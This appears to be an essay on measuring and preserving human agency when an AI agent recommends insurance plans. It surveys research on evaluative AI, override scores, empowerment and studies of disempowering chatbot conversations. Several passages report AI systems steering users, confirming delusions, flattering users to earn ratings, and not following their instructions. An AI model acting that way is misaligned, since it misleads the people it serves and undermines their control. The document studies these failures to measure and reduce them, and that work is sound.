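Insurance buyers often wrongly assume that the plan with the lowest premium costs least overall. The agent can correct this by showing that Plan A becomes cheaper than Plan B above $2,460 of care. But it shouldn't assume that everyone who chooses a low premium has made this mistake. Some buyers know the arithmetic and choose Plan B because they can't afford another $80 a month.

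### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) criticises both contrastive explanations and asking people to think first, because the AI still picks an answer and defends it. He compares this to a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to do and then why. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller wants AI to be more like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

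His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible conditions to three, and the doctor chooses which to examine. For one type of skin cancer, the tool might list the lesion's colour and location as evidence for the diagnosis and its itchiness and asymmetric shape as evidence against. The doctor can ask for the same kind of evidence about the other conditions. An agent comparing insurance plans could likewise narrow 80 to two and give the strongest points for and against each.

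If an agent is much better than the buyer at predicting which plan will cost least, hiding its answer will lead some buyers to pick a worse plan, and this loss grows as AI improves. Reading evidence also takes more effort, and Miller concedes that people may ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations. He recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider, and accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made in bulk.

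In experiments reported in *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), people who got evidence for and against each option made more accurate decisions than people who got recommendations. They relied on the AI less, but rejected good support only slightly more often.

How much advice is wasted also depends on the question. If the buyer wants to know which plan costs less with $4,000 of care, the agent should answer. But it can't know whether avoiding a large bill is worth $960 a year to this buyer, so it has no good advice to withhold on that point. Miller acknowledges, in comparing designs, that evaluative AI doesn't help people work out what they value. The agent should therefore give the evidence and also ask the buyer whether the trade-off is worth it.

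The agent can also wait to give its recommendation until the buyer has a view or asks for the recommendation, as in the sample handoff message. When it recommends a plan, it can include the best reason to disagree. Miller describes a 2003 study in which the trainee anaesthetists who made the best decisions settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it.

### Assumptions a person can edit

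Evidence about a plan can mislead if the assumptions behind the plan are wrong. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* describes a tool that lets people correct an AI's assumptions before it makes a picture, story or video. If someone asks for a picture of a cat hosting a party, the tool draws a diagram of the scene, with solid borders around things the person mentioned and dashed borders around things the AI added, such as a patio. The person can edit both. The tool also asks questions with several possible answers, including "You Decide". It then rewrites the request to include the changes and lets the person review it before the AI makes the picture.

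Eight people from the researchers' own institution tried the tool, and all of them felt that its questions gave them more agency than their usual AI tools did. One designer said the questions "highlighted my assumptions". But another participant had chosen from so many suggested options that they no longer knew whether the result was what they had wanted. The study had no control group and measured only how people felt, so it suggests that editable assumptions are worth testing but doesn't show that they give people more control.

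The same design would suit insurance. The agent might assume that the buyer will need $1,200 of care next year because they needed that much last year. On that assumption, Plan B costs $960 less. A buyer who is planning knee surgery could change the figure to $4,000, and Plan A would then cost $1,540 less. Correcting the assumption is easier than arguing with the recommendation, and the buyer can do it without knowing how the agent compares plans.

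### Two explanations of one recommendation

Here is an explanation of Plan B that mainly persuades:

> Plan B is the best match for you. It includes your doctor and costs $400 a month, well below your $500 limit. You'll save $960 a year compared with Plan A. You needed little care last year, so you have no reason to pay extra for a deductible you probably won't reach.

The facts in the explanation are true, but it leaves out the $7,000 deductible. Its last sentence also presents a judgment about risk as if it followed from last year's bills. A buyer who wanted to disagree would have to find these problems alone.

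This explanation makes the same recommendation but gives the buyer more to work with:

> The agent recommends Plan B because it costs least if you need about $1,200 of care, as you did last year. It assumes you have no surgery planned. You can change either assumption. The agent rejected Plan A because its premiums are $960 a year higher, but Plan A costs less if you need more than $2,460 of care, and could save you $4,540 in a very bad year. It rejected Plan C, at $370 a month, because your doctor isn't in the network. It couldn't read 20 of the 100 plans. You can decide whether avoiding the risk of a much larger bill is worth $960 a year.

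The rejected and unread plans have their own place in the message, which makes it harder for the agent to leave them out without the buyer noticing. The statement about the doctor should link to the directory. This version is longer, and some buyers won't read it, so the company could put the question and the two plans' costs first and let people open the rest.

### What makes an objection effective

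Suppose the buyer replies, "I couldn't pay a $7,000 bill." The objection is effective only if the agent changes its recommendation or explains why it won't. If the agent just thanks the buyer and recommends Plan B again, the buyer may stop objecting, as people reportedly do when a system ignores their corrections.

The right response depends on what the buyer is objecting to:

| The buyer's objection | Effective response | Ineffective response |
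|---|---|---|
| "I couldn't pay a $7,000 bill." | Recommend Plan A instead | Repeat that a large bill is unlikely |
| "Plan C does include my doctor." | Check again, then correct the mistake or show the directory entry | Agree without checking |
| "Find me something under $350." | Explain that no plan the agent could read includes the doctor at that price, and ask which limit matters more | Drop the doctor without telling the buyer |

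The buyer knows better than the agent how large a bill they could pay, so the agent has no basis for rejecting an objection about that. But whether Plan C includes the buyer's doctor is a matter of fact. Giving in to a mistaken objection about it would be as bad as ignoring the buyer, because they could lose the doctor they wanted to keep.

An agent that explains why it disagrees can also pressure the buyer into giving in. In the exercise experiment, participants who had first chosen for themselves still followed bad advice as often as everyone else once the AI argued against their choice. The agent should therefore give its reason and evidence once, then follow the buyer's decision. It can still refuse to do anything unlawful, such as misstating the buyer's income on the application, but it should say that it is refusing and hand the application back.

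The objection also has to reach the system that carries out the task. In the creative tool, people's edits become part of the request sent to the AI, though the AI may not follow them. An insurance agent would need to apply a correction to the comparison, the application and next year's renewal, and show the buyer what changed. If the buyer raises the expected cost of care to $4,000, the recommendation should switch to Plan A. If they raise it only to $2,000, the agent can keep recommending Plan B, as long as it explains that Plan B would still cost $460 less.

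## How to measure whether agency is preserved

A company can quickly test whether its insurance agent switches to Plan A when a buyer raises the expected cost of care to $4,000. It is harder to find out whether buyers have kept their agency, meaning both actual control over the result and decision authority. Researchers can look for evidence in five places:

| What they observe | What it can detect | How it can mislead |
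|---|---|---|
| What people say | Pressure, frustration, feeling left out | People can feel in charge of a choice that somebody steered |
| What people do with the AI | Whether they catch mistakes or accept everything | Someone who never objects may be inattentive, or the AI may never be wrong |
| What people do without it | Lost skill, giving up, poor understanding | They may no longer need the skill |
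| What caused the choice | How far the AI's recommendation determined it | The AI may have given them good reasons |
| What the AI does | Whether it asks, steers or takes over | Simulated users may not behave like real ones |

### What people say

Ratings are easy to collect and good at detecting unpleasant experiences, such as the pressure that questionnaires on psychological needs measure. They are worse at detecting influence that people don't notice. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment with secretly biased advisers. In financial scenarios, 97.5% of participants called the neutral adviser helpful, and 86.8% said the same of one that promoted worse options. In emotional scenarios, the two advisers' ratings were nearly the same, at 87.2% and 86.5%.

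People also like advice that agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 95 participants explained why they preferred a particular AI adviser, and 31 said that it matched their own thinking, values or choices. An AI insurance agent could therefore earn good ratings by agreeing with its buyers, including those who misunderstand deductibles.

Questions with checkable answers are more useful than asking people whether they feel in control. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) tested an interface that shows other analyses an AI agent could have run. Some participants said it gave them more agency, and two-thirds preferred it, but participants rarely suggested an alternative method when asked what they would try next. An insurance buyer may likewise feel in charge but be unable to name any plan except the one they bought. The company could ask buyers to name another plan and to say which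 of their requests changed the result, then check their answers against the agent's records.

### Scoring overrides

An override rate is the share of an AI's recommendations that people reject. Companies can easily calculate it from their logs, but it doesn't show whether people reject the right ones. Suppose 90 of an agent's 100 recommendations are right, and three people each reject ten:

| | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Override score |
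|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 1.00 − 0.00 = 1.00 |
| **Ben** | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.00 |
| **Carla** | 0 of 10 | 10 of 90 | 0.00 − 0.11 = −0.11 |

All three have an override rate of 10%. Ana caught every mistake, Ben might as well have rejected recommendations at random, and Carla rejected only good advice. The score in the last column separates them:

override score = P(reject | advice is wrong) − P(reject | advice is right)

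This difference has the same form as ΔP, with the quality of the advice in place of the person's action. Medical researchers use the same difference to rate diagnostic tests and call it Youden's J.

The score can change a lot while the override rate stays almost the same. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with hard factual questions, people who saw only the AI's answer rejected 22% of wrong answers and 33% of right ones, a score of −0.11. People who also saw links to sources rejected 32% and 27%, a score of 0.05. Half of the answers were right, so the override rate rose only from 27.5% to 29.5%.

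A company should also weight mistakes by their cost, since missing one $500 error matters more than missing ten $5 errors. It should check how good the final choices were too, because rejecting bad advice doesn't help a buyer who then chooses something worse.

These measures work only when there is a right answer. A company can score how buyers respond when the agent is wrong about a doctor or exceeds their $500 limit, but it can't score how they weigh a low premium against a high deductible.

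Another way to use logs is to count the decisions each party makes. Anthropic did this for sessions with its coding agent, using a classifier that credited every decision to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Such a count describes the division of labour well, but it can credit a person with a decision the agent suggested. If an analyst types "use yield per hectare" because the agent has just argued for it, the log contains a clear instruction from the analyst.

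### What people can do without the AI

Researchers can take the AI away to test whether people can still do the work and whether they still try, as in the experiments on persistence with fraction problems. Ma and colleagues want evaluations to also test whether people can still judge the work they produce with an agent.

People can lose a skill without losing agency. Drivers who rely on satellite navigation may forget how to find their way without it and still get where they want to go. A fair test for insurance buyers would measure whether they understand the trade-off between a low premium and the risk of a large bill. It would also include people who had never used the AI agent, because many buyers couldn't have explained the trade-off before using the agent either.

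### How much the AI's recommendation matters

The coin-flip trial with 50 analysts offers a way to measure influence when no answer is right. Take two defensible options, A and B, and let a coin flip determine which one the agent favours. Then:

influence = P(A | agent leans A) − P(A | agent leans B)

In that trial, where analysts adopted the agent's option 86% of the time, the influence was 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72.

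The coin flip is essential for distinguishing influence from accurate prediction. Suppose an ordinary agent always recommends A, and 86% of people choose A. They may be following the agent, or the agent may be good at predicting what they want. If 86% would still choose A after the agent recommended B, its influence is 0.86 − 0.86 = 0. When the coin is fair and the two groups are the same size, influence also equals twice the adoption rate minus one, so an adoption rate of 50% means no influence.

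A company can do the same subtraction for anything it can randomise, such as which plan is listed first or which box is already ticked. Adding a third group that gets no recommendation would show what people choose on their own.

Influence alone can't establish whether people have kept their authority. It may be high because they had no preference or heard a good argument. It can also be low when the company has removed the best plan from every buyer's shortlist, because the coin flip between the remaining two plans can't detect the removal.

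Asking people for their views beforehand helps with the first problem. Suppose two agents each have an influence of 0.6 on buyers, half of whom had no view at the start. The first agent has an influence of 1.0 on the buyers without a view and 0.2 on the rest, while the second has an influence of 0.6 on both groups. The first mostly influences buyers who had no view, while the second often changes the choices of those who already had one. It was therefore useful that Herdağdelen and colleagues separately estimated the agent's effect on analysts who had already taken a side.

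Asking people for their view may make them think harder or feel committed to that view, so the agent's measured influence could be lower than its influence in ordinary use. To check, the researcher can ask only a randomly chosen half of the participants for their view and compare the agent's influence on the two halves.

### Empowerment in bits

Information theory offers a more general measure of how much a person could affect what happens next. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 under the name empowerment:

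empowerment = max I(A; S′)

A is the person's action and S′ is the state of the world some time later. Their mutual information, I(A; S′), is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. "Max" means the highest value that any way of choosing actions could achieve, so empowerment measures the influence a person could have, whether or not they use it.

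If a buyer can reliably get any one of four plans, their empowerment over the plan is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the agent cuts the list to two, it falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the agent buys the plan it ranks highest, whatever the buyer chooses, it is 0. Unreliability also reduces empowerment. With two plans and an agent that buys the wrong one 10% of the time, the buyer has about 0.53 bits, roughly half the 1 bit they would have with a reliable agent.

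The measure ignores whether the options matter to the person and whether the person can tell them apart. A choice among four plans that differ only in the colour of the membership card scores 2 bits, while a choice between two plans, only one of which covers the buyer's cancer treatment, scores 1 bit. A choice among all 100 plans on the market would score 6.6 bits, even for a buyer who couldn't tell them apart.

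Empowerment also doesn't measure whether people know what their actions do. If a fault shuffled the labels on four "buy" buttons, each button would still buy a different plan, so the buyer would still have 2 bits of empowerment but could get the plan they wanted only by luck. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes a related mathematical point, that relabelling can leave mutual information unchanged while a decoder's success rate falls to zero. Empowerment therefore covers two of the conditions for decision authority, real alternatives and a choice that takes effect, but not information, ability or values.

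Researchers have nevertheless tried to design machines that raise people's empowerment, because a machine can do this without knowing what they want. Christoph Salge and Polani proposed a substitute for Asimov's laws of robotics in which one of the rules is to keep human empowerment high. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to an assistant that completes a programmer's code. Its training method, Empower, looks for text so predictable that writing it involves little choice.

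Empower uses a language model to estimate how likely each continuation is. Suppose the next three pieces of code have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50, each given the code before it. The combined probability is 0.86 for the first two pieces and 0.43 for all three. With a threshold of 0.8, Empower trains the assistant to write the first two pieces and then stop. The assistant writes the routine code, and the programmer writes the part where the program could go in several directions. Under certain assumptions, the method approximates an upper limit on the empowerment of the text the assistant writes.

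An insurance agent trained this way might fill in the buyer's address but let the buyer choose the deductible. But a predictable choice can still be important. If 95% of buyers agree to share their medical records with an insurer, the agent could tick the consent box for everyone. The method would need a list of decisions that the agent must always leave to the buyer, however predictable they are.

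### Testing what the AI does

A company can also test an assistant's conduct without involving any users. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, tested 25 models on six behaviours that they think support human agency:

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out information the assistant needs | 24.2% |
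| Avoid value manipulation | States an odd value, such as a love of palindromic numbers, that conflicts with making money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a paragraph of facts | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
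| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the assistant to be a partner, friend or professional adviser | 33.0% |

("Defer" in the fourth row means that the assistant leaves the decision to the user.)

For each behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote and rated 3,000 candidate messages, and the researchers kept 500 varied ones from the best 2,000. Another OpenAI model, o3, then scored each reply by deducting points from ten. For example, one simulated student asked for help understanding a statistics problem but didn't want a direct explanation. Replies lost seven points for giving the final answer and four for asking no guiding questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested an experiment the student could run and scored ten, while Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer and scored zero.

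To check the scoring, 468 people rated 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the other raters was 0.32. o3 was therefore at least as consistent with the average rating as a typical person, but the low agreement among people suggests there is no settled view of which replies support agency.

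The newest models tested were GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025, so the scores are now historical. Progress was uneven. Twelve of the older models scored below 10% for asking clarifying questions, while four of the newest scored between 62% and 81%. Over the same period, Claude models' scores for maintaining social boundaries fell from about 90% for the 3.5 generation to between 12% and 24% for the Claude 4 models. Anthropic's models were the best at leaving important decisions to users (59.5%) and the worst at avoiding value manipulation (25.1%). Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on general improvements in AI to increase support for agency.

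Some of the scoring is debatable. A user who explicitly asks the assistant to decide may be delegating willingly, but the assistant loses points for agreeing. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced user may prefer a good guess to a clarifying question, and they warn developers against training models to raise the scores. Each test is a single message, so the tests miss anything that builds up over a long conversation, such as an agent that keeps returning to a plan the buyer has rejected.

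An AI agent may not follow its instructions, so its behaviour needs to be tested. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined an agent that helped people reflect on their decisions, using different instructions in two studies. When the researchers changed the limit on reply length, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. But it challenged people in about 1% of its turns whether its instructions asked for challenges or never mentioned them. A company that tells its AI insurance agent to "question the buyer's assumptions" should count how often the agent does so.

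### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of lost agency in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. It calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. An insurance agent could disempower a buyer by misstating a deductible, pressuring them into caring mainly about the premium, or buying a plan that doesn't reflect what they care about.

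A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these results. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as users regretting a message they had sent. The rates below come from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of it:

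| Type | What counts as severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user routinely leaves moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

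(The last column includes conversations with moderate potential, so it can be higher than the one before it.)

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In some of the worst cases, users sent romantic or family messages that Claude had written, then said things like "it wasn't me".

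Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average, for all three types. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own. But users who had apparently come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings. Ratings were therefore least useful for detecting problems that users hadn't noticed.

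This is a problem for companies that train assistants on user approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies during training by how likely people are to prefer them, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring replies didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common, so training on those scores probably wouldn't remove the problem.

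The rates are rough estimates. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but there are only four levels, so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Severe action distortion is also rare enough that if the classifier wrongly rated 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations as severe for it, those mistakes would make up about 60% of the severe ratings for that type. People who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so, which would make the rates in the last column too low.

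The analysis also covers only Claude, and several of the researchers work for the company that makes it. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, people were using it differently, or different people were giving feedback.

A flagged conversation isn't proof that someone lost authority. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to an AI is disempowering only if it leads people away from their values or the facts. A transcript usually isn't enough to tell whether this happened, so a company that wants to know has to ask people what they value before the AI advises them.

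### A small test battery for the insurance agent

Before involving any buyers, the company can take a sample request, change only "low deductible" to "low premium", and run each version through the agent 100 times. If the agent recommends a low-deductible plan 90 times for the first version and 30 times for the second, the request's ΔP is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The company should also compare the agent's shortlists with the full market, because no later measure will reveal a good plan that every buyer missed.

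With real buyers, three measures would cover most of what matters:

| When | What the company does | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Asks buyers whether they would rather pay $80 more a month or risk a bill up to $5,500 larger | Many buyers don't understand the question |
| During | Flips a coin to determine whether the agent recommends Plan A or Plan B | The coin determines what people buy, whatever they said beforehand |
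| After | A week later, and without the agent, asks buyers to explain their choice, answer the case for the other plan, and work out which plan is cheaper with $4,000 of care | Buyers can't explain the choice, or they change their minds as soon as they read the other case |

The coin flip should include only buyers whose limits both plans meet. The agent should argue honestly for whichever plan it recommends. The company should tell buyers in advance that it is testing different recommendations, and run the test early enough for them to switch plans before enrollment closes. To measure override scores, the company can plant mistakes in practice purchases, where nobody can end up with the wrong insurance.

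The first two measures are most useful together. Here are invented results for two agents, each tested on equal numbers of both kinds of buyer. The figures are the share of buyers who chose Plan A, which has the higher premium and the lower deductible:

| What the buyer said beforehand | First agent recommends A / B | Second agent recommends A / B |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd pay more to avoid a large bill" | 90% / 70% | 90% / 20% |
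| "I'd rather have the low premium" | 40% / 10% | 80% / 10% |

The first agent's influence is 0.20 on the first kind of buyer and 0.30 on the second, an average of 0.25. Averaged over both recommendations, 80% of the buyers who feared a large bill chose Plan A, compared with 25% of the others. That difference of 0.55 means that what buyers had said mattered about twice as much as the coin. The second agent's influence is 0.70 on both kinds of buyer, and their rates of choosing Plan A differ by only 0.10. The coin mostly determined which plan these buyers got, even though they made the final click.

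The 0.70 is firmer evidence than the 0.55, because the company randomised the recommendation but couldn't randomise what people value. Buyers who fear large bills may also be sicker or poorer. With 200 buyers for each recommendation, the margin of error on an agent's overall influence would be about 10 percentage points at most, which is easily small enough to tell these two agents apart.

The follow-up a week later can then help to show whether the second agent persuaded its buyers or they just went along with it.

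The company should ask only a random half of the buyers the question about premiums and large bills, to see whether asking changes the agent's influence. If the influence is 0.25 on buyers who answered the question and 0.60 on those who never saw it, then asking more than halved it, and the company should start asking every buyer.
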